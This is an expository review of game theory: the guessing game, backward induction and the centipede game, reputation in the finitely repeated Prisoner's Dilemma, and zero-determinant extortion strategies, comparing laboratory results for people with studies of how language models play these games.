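### Language models told who their opponents are

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave the game to 28 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three versions of the prompt differed only in whether they described the opponents as humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for 4,200 trials in total. The table gives the median guesses of six of the models.

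| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against both kinds of AI opponent than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, typically guessed 0 against AIs, and the other nine moved only part of the way toward 0. The remaining seven were mostly older or smaller models, and several of those gave the guess for the same level-k step whichever opponents they were told they faced.

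These guesses make sense as best responses to different expectations. (Saying that a model believes something here means only that it acts as if it did.) A guess of 20 is right if the human average will be 30. The average in Nagel's experiment was higher, so if anything, these models slightly overestimated how well people reason. Kim concludes that the models have strong priors about human inferiority in strategic reasoning. But a player who guessed 0 against people because they thought people reasoned well would lose.

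Guessing 0 against other AIs is harder to defend, because it is the right answer against perfect reasoners but would have lost against the models Kim tested. Across all 28 models, the mean guess against "other AI models" was about 8.6, which would make the winning number about 5.8 in a contest with one entry from each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose median guess was 5, would typically have beaten GPT-5.

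*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the instructions from 16 classic human experiments on the guessing game. The published version used five models and collected 50 answers from each for every experiment, according to Dolan. In Nagel's two-thirds game, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, all below the 24.5 that would have won. In her one-half version, people averaged about 27, so the winning number was 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4 came very close with an average of 12.72, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.00. An earlier version of the paper had named Llama as the one model that was not more sophisticated than people, so generalizing from one release of a model to the next is risky.

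The models in this study also changed their guesses to suit the opponents described in the prompt. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that they guessed close to 0 against participants in game theory conferences and much higher against first-year undergraduates. They still tended to overestimate how logically people play, and they lost by playing "too smart". A more direct test would enter a model's guesses in contests with real people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) comes close by building its version of the game from human guesses recorded on MobLab, an online platform for economic games.

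### Self-awareness, beliefs about opponents, or memory

Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness, which he defines as the capacity to adjust strategic reasoning to the type of opponent. He means a functional capacity, not conscious experience. The definition is still too broad, because a student who guesses lower against professors than against first-years would meet it without having thought about herself. The large difference in Kim's data, 20 points in the median, is between guesses against humans and guesses against other AIs, and a model could produce it from a general belief that computers reason better than people.

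Only the difference between guesses against "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is relevant to how a model sees itself. Measured by medians, this difference is 0. Kim replies that twelve of the models could not go lower, and that the average guess was lower for "like you" in 20 of the 21 models. GPT-4.1, for instance, averaged 5.10 against other AIs and 0.86 against AIs like itself. So the phrase "like you" has a small, fairly consistent effect.

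It is less clear that the effect comes from self-knowledge. "Other AI models" might include weak ones that guess 33 or 50, while "like you" suggests opponents who have followed the same argument. A model that interprets the phrase this way needs some idea of how models like it reason, which could count as a limited form of self-modelling. It could also be taking the phrase as a hint that all the players are equally rational, which is the textbook assumption for deriving 0. The result also does not show that the models expected their opponents to act as exact copies, because if every player were certain to choose the same number, they would all tie whatever it was and have no reason to prefer 0.

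According to Dolan, the models in the 16 replayed experiments guessed lower when the prompt described them as good at cognitive reflection, and higher when it described them as bad at it or as angry. Researchers have found changes in the same direction in people. Since a made-up description of the player can also change the guess, a response to "like you" is weak evidence that the model used any knowledge of itself.

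The models may also be remembering the answers. The guessing game is famous, and Kim's prompt gives its usual name, so a model that has read about the experiments could recall that 0 is the equilibrium and that a number around 20 does well against people. This would explain the 20 and the 0, but it is compatible with the explanation from beliefs, because people also get many of their beliefs about strangers from reading. The possibility matters for predicting what the models would do elsewhere, because a model that has only memorized the answer may fail in an unfamiliar game that calls for the same reasoning.

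Alekseenko and colleagues found that the models guessed low in the two-player game, but Dolan reports that none of the models' explanations correctly identified 0 as a dominant strategy. This is what we would expect if the models had carried over the familiar argument about large groups. It isn't conclusive, since many people also fail to see that 0 is dominant, including most of Barak and Costa-Gomes's students.

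Rewording the game would be a better check. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a forecast of investor sentiment about a stock index, or of the share of viewers who will give a new show five stars. The fraction and the range of numbers can vary too, so remembering 22 would help little. Kim didn't reword the game in this way, and he lists the dependence on his wording as a limitation. If his three labels had the same effect in a reworded game with a new fraction, memory of the famous version would be a much less likely explanation.

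### From a belief to an action

All these interpretations infer a player's belief from the player's guess, which is valid only if players act on their beliefs. People don't always do this, even when they have no uncertainty. In another part of their experiment, Barak and Costa-Gomes gave the students an on-screen calculator and the exact guesses of eight computerized opponents. Of the 72 students, 13 still failed to give a best response.

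Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the same gap inside language models. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal workings are open to researchers. In one set of games, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that picked each of its two actions with a fixed probability. The model saw the payoffs and all past moves, but not the probabilities.

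Sobotka and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple statistical tool that estimates a fact from the numbers passing through a network, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the model's internal state just before the model chose an action. They called this estimate the model's internal belief, worked out the best response to it, and compared that response's payoff with that of the model's actual choices. The best response did better in about 95% of games. For Llama, it captured 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's own play.

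When asked directly, the models stated beliefs that were less accurate than their internal ones in most of the games, and they didn't fully act on those stated beliefs either. This was partly because they preferred one action letter over another. When the researchers wrote the internal belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not reliably improve. When the researchers shifted the models' internal state towards a different belief about the opponent, the choices moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance.

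The models may not really have had these beliefs. The best estimate of a fixed opponent's move probabilities is close to a count of its past moves, and Sobotka and colleagues found that a similar tool working directly from the prompt came close to matching the probe. The information was therefore available to the model, but the model may never have used it as a prediction. The models also had to answer with a single letter, while Kim's models wrote out their reasoning first. Neither objection changes the fact that the models earned less than they could have by using the information.

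Newer models can learn about an opponent well. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), people and several frontier models played rock-paper-scissors against opponents with fixed, exploitable patterns. The frontier models won more often than people because they spotted the patterns faster, probably by keeping track of more of the opponent's history. The best response in that game is obvious once a player has predicted the next move, so players are less likely to waste an accurate prediction.

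### Expecting cooperation and defecting anyway

In the guessing game, a label can matter only by changing what a player expects, because everyone wants the same prize. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can also change how much the player cares about the opponent. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, tested this in the laboratory with an artificial agent that behaved like a human and played on behalf of one. They recorded subjects' choices and asked them what they expected their partner to do. In one-shot games, subjects cooperated equally often with the agent and with other people. In games with a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent. They were also more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate.

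One explanation is that people give less weight to a machine's payoff. Suppose a player adds w times the other's payoff to their own. With the payoffs used here, cooperating with someone who is sure to cooperate gives 2 + 2w, and defecting gives 3 − w, so the player should cooperate if w is above 1/3. Somebody who gives a person a weight of 0.5 and a program a weight of 0.1 would cooperate with the person and defect against the program, even if they were sure both would cooperate.

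The one-shot games count against this explanation, because a lower w should have reduced cooperation there too. In a repeated game, people also have beliefs about how the partner will react. If they think that a program will keep cooperating after a defection, while a person would retaliate, they expect to lose less by defecting against the program. A prediction of the partner's next move doesn't capture this difference, so the experiment doesn't show whether people cared less about the agent or expected it to be more forgiving.

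The effect of playing against a machine depends on the agent and the setting. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that agents powered by language models can overcome people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end against GPT-5.2, with a chance to chat beforehand. Cooperation was high, and at first it was about as common as between people in an earlier experiment.

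Language models differ far more in how much they cooperate than in how well they reason about opponents. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including models newer than Kim's, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.90 on a measure of strategic depth that includes the guessing game, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or generation did, but models from the same developer could still differ widely. GPT-5.4, for example, cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more often than GPT-5 Nano.

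Affonso attributes these differences mainly to training. They could reflect a model's goals or how it expects its partner to respond. Cooperation rates alone don't distinguish between the two. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, could take account of its opponents in another game. In Kim's experiment, its median guess was 22 against humans and 0 against other AIs.

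## Games with a known last round: what a small doubt about the opponent does

Suppose that Ann and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times and both know that the tenth round is the last. If they cooperated throughout, each would get 20. But in the tenth round there are no later rounds to influence, so each defects, as in a single game. Both can foresee this, and nothing they do in the ninth round will change it, so they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start and both finish with 0. Game theorists call this method backward induction. It solves a game from its last move to its first, assuming a best response at every step, and it gives the same answer for a thousand rounds as for ten.

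The standard example in debates about backward induction is Robert Rosenthal's centipede game. Ann and Bob take turns, and whoever is to move can stop the game or let it continue. These are the payoffs that Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses, for a game of six moves:

| The game stops at | Who stops it | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 |
| Move 2 | Bob | 1 | 4 |
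| Move 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 |
| Move 4 | Bob | 3 | 6 |
| Move 5 | Ann | 6 | 5 |
| Move 6 | Bob | 5 | 8 |
| The end | Nobody | 8 | 7 |

Bob would stop at move 6, because 8 is better than 7. Ann expects this, so she would stop at move 5 and get 6 instead of 5. Bob would therefore stop at move 4, and the same reasoning continues back to move 1, where Ann stops and takes 2. If they had both let the game run to the end, she would have had 8 and Bob 7.

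### What Bob should think if Ann does not stop

According to Dekel and Siniscalchi's *Epistemic Game Theory* (2015), game theorists long thought it obvious that players must behave like this if their rationality is common knowledge. Robert Aumann made the idea precise and proved it in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). His theorem covers games in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. In these games, players reach the backward induction outcome if it is common knowledge that they are substantively rational, meaning that each would choose rationally at every point where they might have to move, including points that the game never reaches. Nobody disputes the proof, and Capretta verified it in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* using Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

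Critics including Ken Binmore, Philip Reny and Robert Stalnaker object to what the theorem assumes about surprises. Suppose Ann lets the game continue at move 1. By the theorem, she would have stopped if their rationality were common knowledge, so Bob has to give up some belief. He could doubt that Ann is rational, doubt that she believes he is rational, or have some higher-order doubt, as *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out. In *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, Battigalli and Bonanno (1999) describe a common principle for such cases, keeping as many old beliefs as possible, but that alone doesn't determine which belief Bob should drop.

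Bob's best move depends on which belief about Ann he adopts. If he stops at move 2, he gets 4. If he continues, he gets 3 if Ann stops at move 3, and he can get 6 if she continues again. So he should continue if he thinks the chance that she will continue again is above 1/3. Ann would have got 2 by stopping at move 1. By continuing, she risks getting only 1 for the chance of getting 4, which is rational if she thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that her move will persuade Bob to continue. Once she has continued, Bob seems to lose his reason for expecting her to stop.

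Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, argues that whether a choice is rational depends on how players would revise their beliefs after a surprise, as well as on what they believe at the start. In a small example by Joseph Halpern, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann can stop the game immediately, which gives each player 2. If she continues, Bob can stop for 1 each. If he continues too, Ann chooses between 0 each and 3 each. Under backward induction, both players continue and get 3 each. But suppose that Bob, if Ann surprised him by continuing, would come to think that she might blunder at the end. He would stop to be safe. Ann knows this, so she stops first and takes 2. She would have made the right choice at the end, and Bob would have acted sensibly on what he then believed. Their rationality, in Stalnaker's sense, can be common knowledge even though they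 miss the backward induction outcome.

*Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) shows that Aumann and Stalnaker are both right on their own definitions. They differ over what it means to say that Bob would choose rationally if the game reached him. Aumann requires Bob's hypothetical choice to make sense given what he actually knows, including that Ann will choose well later, while Stalnaker requires it to make sense given what Bob would believe if Ann had made the unexpected move.

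In a 1998 paper, Aumann tries to avoid the question of what players would do after a surprise. For the centipede game, he assumes only that players choose rationally at the points the game actually reaches, and that this is common knowledge at the start. Suppose the latest move that play can reach under this assumption is move 5. Everyone then knows that the game never goes further, so at move 4 Bob knows that Ann will stop at move 5 and leave him with 5. He could have had 6 by stopping, so continuing was irrational, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument shows that no other move after the first can be the latest one reached. Each step uses only the last move that play can reach and the one just before it, so the argument doesn't depend on how anyone would respond to a surprise.

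This answers the objection that the conclusion undermines itself, at least for this game, though Aumann notes that the weaker assumption isn't enough in every game. Bob still has no guidance on what to think if Ann continues, because he can infer only that their rationality wasn't common knowledge.

Later work identified which beliefs about the future lead to backward induction. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that each player needs to know that the others will be rational at later moves, but needn't know that they were rational at earlier ones. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) use a condition called strong belief, under which a player keeps believing that the others are rational as long as the moves so far permit it. If the players are rational and have common strong belief in rationality, they reach the backward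 induction outcome. Clausing (2004), in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, finds that a true common belief in rationality before the game starts is not enough.

Whether a player should keep such beliefs after a surprising move depends on who made it. Binmore (1997), in *Rationality and backward induction*, complains that formal models leave out the context needed to settle this. His complaint seems fair. If a stranger who has just skimmed the rules continues at move 1, Bob has good reason to expect more moves like it, but if a game theorist does so, Bob might suspect a plan.

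### A small chance of tit-for-tat

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a slight doubt about the opponent can make cooperation rational. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, suppose that Bob assigns a small probability p to Ann being a tit-for-tat player, who cooperates in the first round and then copies Bob's previous move. Otherwise, she is selfish and rational, like Bob.

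In a two-round game, a selfish Ann defects both times. She can't gain by cooperating in the first round, because Bob will defect in the last round whatever she does. Bob only has to decide what to do in the first round.

| Bob's plan | Ann plays tit-for-tat | Ann is selfish | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 2 + 3 = 5 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1 |
| Defect twice | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3p |

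If p is the probability that the other player plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first is at least as good as defecting when 6p − 1 ≥ 3p, or p ≥ 1/3. A selfish player who is almost certain that the other will defect should defect too, but a one-in-three chance of facing a tit-for-tat player is enough to justify cooperating first.

In a longer game, Bob can cooperate until Ann first defects and then defect for good. He then loses at most 1 to a selfish Ann, however long the game is, while a tit-for-tat Ann gives him 2 in every round. If a selfish Ann always defects, and Bob also defects in the last round whatever Ann has done, this plan beats defecting throughout an n-round game once p exceeds 1/(2n − 1). That threshold is about 5% for ten rounds and 0.5% for a hundred.

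But Bob has a better option if a selfish Ann would reveal herself by defecting in the first round. He can defect in the first round, then cooperate in the second if she cooperated in the first. Against a tit-for-tat player, he gets 3 and −1 in the first two rounds instead of 2 and 2, so he loses 2. Against a selfish Ann, he avoids losing 1. If these were his only considerations, cooperating in the first round would still require p to be at least 1/3, even in a game of a thousand rounds.

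Much smaller doubts are enough because a selfish Ann will not reveal that she is selfish. If she defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, Bob learns that she is selfish and both defect from then on, so she gets at most 3. If she imitates tit-for-tat, Bob still thinks there is a chance p that she is a tit-for-tat player. He can secure an expected payoff of at least 2pn − 1 from the n remaining rounds by cooperating until she defects. A tit-for-tat player's total is never more than 4 below the other player's, because the other can get ahead by only one unanswered defection. So imitation guarantees Ann a payoff that grows with n and exceeds 3 when enough rounds remain.

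With the payoffs used here, the proof by Kreps and colleagues implies that a selfish Ann is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 5/p + 2 rounds remain, or 52 rounds if p is 10%. Both kinds of Ann do the same thing during this time, so Bob learns nothing about her and p doesn't change. He would lose 2 by defecting early and gain no information, so he has no reason to try it.

The same reasoning limits how often anyone defects. Bob can guarantee himself nearly 2 in every early round by cooperating. The most he could gain by doing otherwise depends on the last stretch, whose length depends on p but not on the length of the game. Each early defection lowers his total payoff, so he will defect early only a limited number of times. In the equilibria that can't be improved for both players at once, nobody defects while more than 5/p + 3 rounds remain. If p is 10% and the game has a thousand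 rounds, Ann and Bob cooperate for at least the first 947. Kreps and colleagues say that their limits are not tight. With p = 1, the formula allows defection in the last eight rounds, although Bob should defect only in the last one. They don't work out the endgame in full because it is very complicated.

Ann and Bob can cooperate even if Bob knows that Ann is selfish, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling him, and he pretends to be fooled because he gains from it too. Kreps and colleagues find the same result one level further, when Ann knows that he knows but Bob isn't sure that she does. Such remote doubts kept Ann and Bob from acting together in the electronic mail game, but here they make cooperation possible.

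Only some kinds of doubt make cooperation possible. If Bob suspects that Ann might enjoy mutual cooperation in a single round, while everyone knows that he doesn't, they both defect in every round. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation until near the end is one of several equilibria. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible. Economists have also applied the idea of an unusual type to other games, such as bargaining with someone who may be too stubborn to give way.

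### What people do in the centipede game

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the classic experiment on the centipede game in 1992. Their subjects played games of four or six moves in which the total payoff doubled each time someone passed. In the four-move game, the first player could stop at once and take 40 cents, leaving 10 for the other. If the first player passed and the second stopped, the first got 20 cents and the second got 80. If both passed, the first player could stop and take $1.60. Only 37 of the 662 games ended at the first move, and in another 23 nobody stopped.

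Passing was sensible against these opponents. The first player risked 20 cents to gain $1.20, so passing was worthwhile if the second player had more than a 1/7 chance of passing too. In the four-move games, second players passed well over half the time. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the behaviour with a model like that of Kreps and colleagues, in which a few players are altruists who always pass and the rest are selfish. They estimated that about 5% of players were altruists, and also allowed for mistakes. A small share of altruists can have a large effect because it gives selfish players a reason to pass early on.

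In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij varied who the players were. Chess players are used to reasoning backward, and other people expect this of them. In a field experiment, chess players faced each other in a six-move game, and 69% of the first movers, including every grandmaster, stopped at once. The researchers then brought students and chess players into a laboratory. Students stopped at the first move in only 3% of games against other students, but in 30% when they were told that their opponents were chess players. Chess players stopped at once about half as often against students as against each other.

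The comparison between the two groups of students is the most informative about the effect of beliefs. Students' skill at backward induction doesn't depend on who their opponents are, so the tenfold increase must come mainly from what they expected of their opponents. Those expectations still fell far short of common knowledge of rationality, which would have made all of them stop.

Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff tested chess players again in *Checkmate* (2011) and found nearly the opposite. Only about 4% of their players stopped the centipede game at the first move, and no grandmaster did. The same players also played Race to 100, in which two people take turns adding a small number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who works backward from 100 can find a winning strategy without trusting the opponent's reasoning. Many players found it, but success in the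 race did not predict stopping early in the centipede game.

So an inability to reason backward doesn't explain why these players continued. They may have expected their opponents to continue, or wanted a larger combined payoff. The two chess studies remain hard to reconcile. Neither establishes what chess players in general believe about one another, and players at one tournament may have different expectations from players at another. But given the results of Levitt and colleagues, one can't assume that rationality is common knowledge among a group of chess players.

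### Repeated dilemmas in the laboratory

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues by varying the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player. Subjects played ten-round games and cooperated more when they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat than when the chance was one in a thousand. They also cooperated more when they kept the same partner for all ten rounds than when they changed partners every round, which made it impossible to build a reputation. Andreoni and Miller conclude that the results strongly support the reputation theory. They also found signs of real altruism, which makes it more reasonable for a selfish player to take the possibility of a cooperative partner seriously.

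If people are only slowly discovering backward induction, cooperation should disappear with practice. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel examined this in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) by reanalysing earlier experiments and running a new one. In the new experiment, people played a four-round or eight-round game 30 times, changing partners between games. People gradually settled on cooperating with a cooperative partner up to some round and defecting from then on. With experience, they first defected in earlier rounds, though no one had taught them backward induction.

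Backward induction predicts a change in this direction, but the change was slow. A player who expects a partner to defect in round 8 gains by defecting in round 7, but has no reason to defect in round 1. Players therefore have reason to defect one round earlier only after enough others have already made the previous shift. The payoffs and the number of rounds also affected how often people cooperated at the start, although backward induction predicts the same behavior in every case. Embrey and colleagues explained much of this by how risky it was to try cooperating. Bob's calculation is similar, because a longer game raises the possible gain from trying to cooperate without raising the possible loss.

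### Language models in the last round

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft from June, reports that language models fail to defect even when they know that a round is the last. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters played a public goods game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for larger groups. In each of ten rounds, four players have 20 tokens each, and every token a player contributes returns 0.4 to each of the four. A contributor loses 0.6 on each token, so selfish players contribute nothing, even though the group gains 0.6.

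In the human data Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions stayed flat or rose slightly at every size. The largest model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. But when the prompt marked the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings Teo tried.

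Teo suggests that the models recall a level of reasoning that fits the general type of game and stick to it, rather than working out what to do in the current round. This would explain why the largest model behaved differently when the game had a fixed end but didn't change its behavior on reaching that end. But the lack of defection in the last round is weaker evidence about backward induction itself. Contributing nothing in that round requires no backward induction, because it is the selfish choice whatever the others do. A model that gave some weight to the other players' payoffs might also keep contributing.

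The finding doesn't hold for newer and larger models, as Teo acknowledges. Affonso told the models in the prompt that each Prisoner's Dilemma would last ten rounds. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at the start and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, which is closest to what backward induction predicts.

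Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the reputation equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues, and trust and reputation appear in the model's written reasoning until the last round. The behaviour fits that account, but it would also fit a simpler rule of cooperating with cooperators and defecting in the last round. One could distinguish the two by changing the model's beliefs about its opponent, as Andreoni and Miller did with people. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for Claude Opus 4.6, but he can't rule out that the model doesn't apply backward induction to cooperation.

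Defecting in the last round can be a habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), models played a ten-round game in which a group tries to collect a target amount. One model skipped its last payment 93% of the time, equally often whether the group still needed the money or would reach the target without it. A player reasoning about the others would have treated the two cases differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closer, mostly skipping the last payment when the group had already reached its target.

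Reasoning backward from the last round also requires information about when that round comes. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes Prisoner's Dilemmas that always lasted 15 rounds, although the prompt gave only the current round number. The models cooperated at rates between 0.89 and 0.95 until the end. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when players think the game is fairly likely to continue, so the models' cooperation in round 15 isn't evidence that they failed to reason backward.

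## Zero-determinant strategies: a theorem that changed the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. If Ann and Bob never know whether another round will follow, they can cooperate in equilibrium even if both are selfish and both know it. Suppose another round follows each round with probability d, and Bob will cooperate until Ann defects and then defect for good. Ann expects 2/(1 − d) in total if she always cooperates. If she defects, she gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. So cooperating is at least as good as defecting if d is 1/3 or more.

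The folk theorem generalizes this result. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published a proof, and the best-known versions are by James Friedman (1971) and by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986). If the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game allows can arise in some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than they could secure alone, which is 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The split can be unequal. For example, Ann could defect in every second round while Bob always cooperates, which gives her 2.5 on average and him 0.5. Each threatens to defect forever if the other departs from this pattern, and Bob accepts it because 0.5 is better than the 0 he would get if they both defected.

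The folk theorem gives a player little guidance, since almost anything can happen in equilibrium. Many people instead took their guidance from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs written by theorists played the repeated game against each other. Tit-for-tat won, and *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) notes that later champions, such as a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, were also largely cooperative. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, but it won because it did reasonably well with many kinds of partner, and fairness came to look like the sensible policy.

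In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that one player can impose a fixed relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. The relation can be very unfair. Earlier work in this literature had mostly missed this result.

### How one player ties the two scores together

Their strategies are memory-one, meaning they depend only on the last round. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Tit-for-tat is an example.

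The simplest proof, which Ethan Akin gives in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), starts from an observation that sounds trivial. In a long game, Ann's rate of cooperation is practically the same whether one counts from the first round or from the second. On average, then, her probability of cooperating doesn't change from one round to the next. If both players have just cooperated, it changes from 1 to p₁. If only she cooperated, it changes from 1 to p₂. If only Bob did, it changes from 0 to p₃, and if neither did, from 0 to p₄. Weighting each change by how often that outcome occurs (v) gives

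v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0.

Bob can influence how often the outcomes occur, but Ann alone chooses the four changes. Suppose she sets each one to a twentieth of her own payoff minus three times Bob's:

| Last round | Ann's payoff − 3 × Bob's | Change | Ann cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Only Ann cooperated | −1 − 9 = −10 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
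| Only Bob cooperated | 3 + 3 = 6 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The left side of the equation is now a twentieth of Ann's average score minus three times Bob's. It has to be zero, so her average is three times his. (The choice of a twentieth keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1, and other small fractions work as well.)

If Bob always cooperates, Ann cooperates in 60% of rounds. She averages 2.4, more than she would get from mutual cooperation, and he averages 0.8. With these payoffs, the relation between the scores means that in the long run Ann cooperates six times for every ten times Bob does, whereas a tit-for-tat player would cooperate as often as he does.

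Press and Dyson's example also has an extortion factor of 3, but they use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Their four probabilities, in the order of the table, are 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. The best scores are about 3.73 for the extortioner and 1.91 for the opponent. The factor applies to each player's score above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, so the extortioner's 2.73 is three times the opponent's 0.91.

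They found their strategies differently, by writing a weighted sum of the two scores as a determinant, a number calculated from a square array of numbers. One column of the array depends only on Ann's strategy. If she makes that column match another, the determinant is zero and so is the weighted sum, which is why the strategies are called zero-determinant.

A longer memory doesn't help Bob, because the proof makes no assumption about how he chooses. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, credits Akin with proving this for opponents with any memory, and adds that earlier work assumed that the frequencies of the outcomes settle in the long run. Bob could play so that they never settle. Even then, the changes in Ann's probability of cooperating can never add up to more than 1 in either direction, so after n rounds her expected average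 is within 20/n of three times his, or within 0.04 after 500 rounds.

Ann can also fix Bob's score. If she cooperates with probabilities 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, he averages exactly 1 whatever he does. She can fix his score anywhere from 0 to 2, but she can't fix her own. Press and Dyson point out that she could vary his score slowly to reward whatever behaviour she likes.

The folk theorem already allowed an unequal result in which Ann gets 2.5 and Bob gets 0.5. But in that equilibrium, Bob has to know the pattern he is supposed to follow and what will happen if he breaks it, and a single mistake leaves him with nothing from then on. Against the extortion strategy, he doesn't need to know anything. His payoff rises a little each time he cooperates more, so he can find his way to full cooperation by trial and error.

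### Whether Bob thinks Ann will change

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" player adjusts his strategy to raise his own score without considering what the other player is trying to do. They simulated ten such players, each improving in small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In all ten cases, the extortioner reached her maximum score of 3.94, while the evolutionary player scored 1.59. They have no proof that this always happens.

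The other kind of player has a theory of mind. He thinks that Ann chose her strategy and might choose another if he made the current one unprofitable. For him the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. By defecting, Bob lowers his own payoff by 0.8 a round and Ann's by 2.4.

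Whether he should resist depends on his beliefs about her. Suppose there are 100 rounds left and he could defect for ten of them in the hope that she will then switch to full cooperation. If we ignore the few rounds it takes for cooperation to resume, resisting lowers his total payoff by 8. If it works, he gains 1.2 in each of the other 90 rounds, or 108 in total. He should resist if he thinks there is at least a 7.4% chance that Ann will yield. If he knows that she has set her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, the chance is zero and he should cooperate every time.

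So extortion works best for a player who can't change strategy, or whose opponent believes she can't. If Ann could choose freely, she would be tempted to abandon extortion even if Bob gave in. She could get 3 by always defecting against someone who cooperates unconditionally, so her extortion and his full cooperation are not a Nash equilibrium. A language model exploited a cooperator in this way in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026). The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of unknown length, and after each sentence of its written reasoning, the researchers estimated its belief about what kind of opponent it faced. In a game against an unconditional cooperator, its probability of defecting rose sharply once it had identified the opponent.

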